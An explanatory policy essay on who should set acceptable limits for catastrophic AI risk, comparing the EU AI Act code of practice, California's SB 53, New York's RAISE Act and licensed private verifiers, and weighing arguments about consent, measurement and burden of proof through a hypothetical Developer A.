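The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the models' most advanced capabilities. Dhiman notes that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

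Signatories must describe and justify how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, they must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add probability estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that there is a point at which the decision would change. They must also allow a safety margin, and may develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

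The code requires tiers of capability, so Developer A couldn't satisfy it with its limit of 1 in 100 alone. Developer A would also have to explain why accepting that much risk is appropriate, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require. But the code sets no maximum probability, and the signatory still writes the tiers. The draft European standard prEN 18228 takes much the same approach for high-risk AI systems.

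The European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's unredacted framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

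If the AI Office thought Developer A's criteria too weak, its best argument would probably be that a developer that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of mass death every year has failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The Office could cite a legal duty, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could not, but it would still have to persuade Developer A, and perhaps a court, without an official figure for acceptable risk. That should be manageable for a limit of 1 in 100 but much harder for 1 in 100,000, which some people would consider reckless and others cautious.

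#### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of highly capable AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set those thresholds.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. But it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Developer A could publish its limit of 1 in 100, keep to it and comply. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about the risk. The state can therefore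 punish Developer A for exceeding its limit, but apparently not for choosing that limit.

Publication is still an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, which allows developers to keep their criteria confidential. The law also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to letting someone other than the developer judge the risk. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have decided that Developer A's limit was unreasonable, whatever its framework said. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's approach of having developers publish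 a framework and comply with it. It also adds a state office to oversee developers, and takes effect in January 2027.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the European code fully covers both deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the two state laws cover them only in part.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Governments could also require developers to use independent verifiers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal for governments to license private regulators, which would verify that AI developers comply with the rules. These verifiers would get their authority from the state and could pay enough to attract experts. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, already sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but it doesn't require access to a developer's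 code or staff.

Licensing wouldn't settle who sets the limit. If the state required verifiers only to check each developer's framework, Developer A would pass again. The state would also have to decide who chooses and pays the verifier, since pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The accreditation bodies behind ISO certificates already do something similar, but they don't set limits on AI risk.

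### Should somebody else set the limit?

#### Consent and competition

The main argument for an outside limit is that most of the people exposed to a catastrophe never agreed to the risk and don't share in the profits. A developer also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would kill a million people, a government values preventing each death at $10 million, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 then has an expected cost of $10 billion a year to society (0.001 × $10 trillion) but at most $1 billion to the developer. Even a developer that carefully weighed the risk against its own interests would count at most a tenth of the harm.

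Competition makes this worse because a developer that spends six months on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so one developer's lax decision can lead another to loosen its criteria. A common limit would remove that excuse, at least among developers subject to the same law.

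Opponents can reply that governments don't speak for everyone exposed either, since a catastrophe could cross borders, and that a government afraid of falling behind a rival country has its own reasons to be lax. But voters can at least remove a government, and officials usually have to give reasons that a court or a newspaper can examine. People exposed to Developer A's risk have no comparable power over its managers.

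#### Measurement and premature numbers

The best argument against a risk limit set by outsiders is that nobody can measure the risk. If competent teams' estimates for the same system differ widely, a strict legal maximum would mostly favour the developer with the most optimistic team.

A regulator could instead limit something easier to observe, such as what a model can do or which safeguards protect it. The EU's code partly does this with its capability tiers. But an observable limit may stop tracking the danger it represents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one said of limits for automated AI research, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes". Concrete limits can also be hard to apply. In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold, even a definition as concrete as "twice as fast" left room for experts to disagree about whether the company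 had reached it.

Under Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal, independent auditors would select a piece of a developer's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues say the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates of Anthropic and OpenAI cover model development as well as products, but they know of no published scheme that makes continued work depend on such a test. The test would give auditors a criterion set outside the developer that they could apply today without using probabilities, but it would cover only one source of danger, since people can fully understand a system that helps others make weapons.

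Critics of numerical limits also worry that an early figure would give developers permission to take risks. If a government announced a maximum of 1 in 10,000, a developer at 1 in 20,000 might stop looking for improvements. Medical device rules address this by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible even below their limit, and an AI law could do the same. Developer A also already uses a numerical limit, which its managers can set as they prefer unless the law sets one.

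#### Fast change

Legislation usually changes more slowly than AI does. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between consecutive risk reports in 2026. If the earlier thresholds had been written into law, the company might have had to keep applying a criterion that METR considered incomplete.

But a developer that is free to correct a bad threshold can also loosen a good one just as a model approaches it. Several developers have already weakened their promises to pause. A law could let a developer tighten its criteria at once but require outside approval to loosen them. People would argue about which changes count as loosening, particularly when a developer replaces one kind of measure with another, as Anthropic did. Still, the developer would have to win those arguments before it relied on the new criterion.

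#### Expertise and the burden of proof

Many experts on the most capable AI are employees or shareholders of its developers. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every shareholder might leave too few qualified auditors. A regulator would face the same shortage and would usually pay less. Even METR, which had unusually good access, found that much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

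This is a better argument against letting regulators estimate the risk than against letting them set the limit. Estimating the risk requires knowledge of models, safeguards and attackers. Choosing between a limit of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 depends mainly on how much danger it is fair to impose on other people, and AI researchers have no special authority on that. A legislature could choose the limit, specialist reviewers could test the developer's estimate, and a regulator with the power to stop a release could act on the result.

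The three would still need a rule for cases in which the reviewers can't agree. Suppose the legal limit is 1 in 1,000,000 and the reviewers' estimates for Developer A's next model fall on both sides of it. Developer A can't release the model if it has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the risk is above it. With estimates this uncertain, the burden of proof could easily matter more than the limit.
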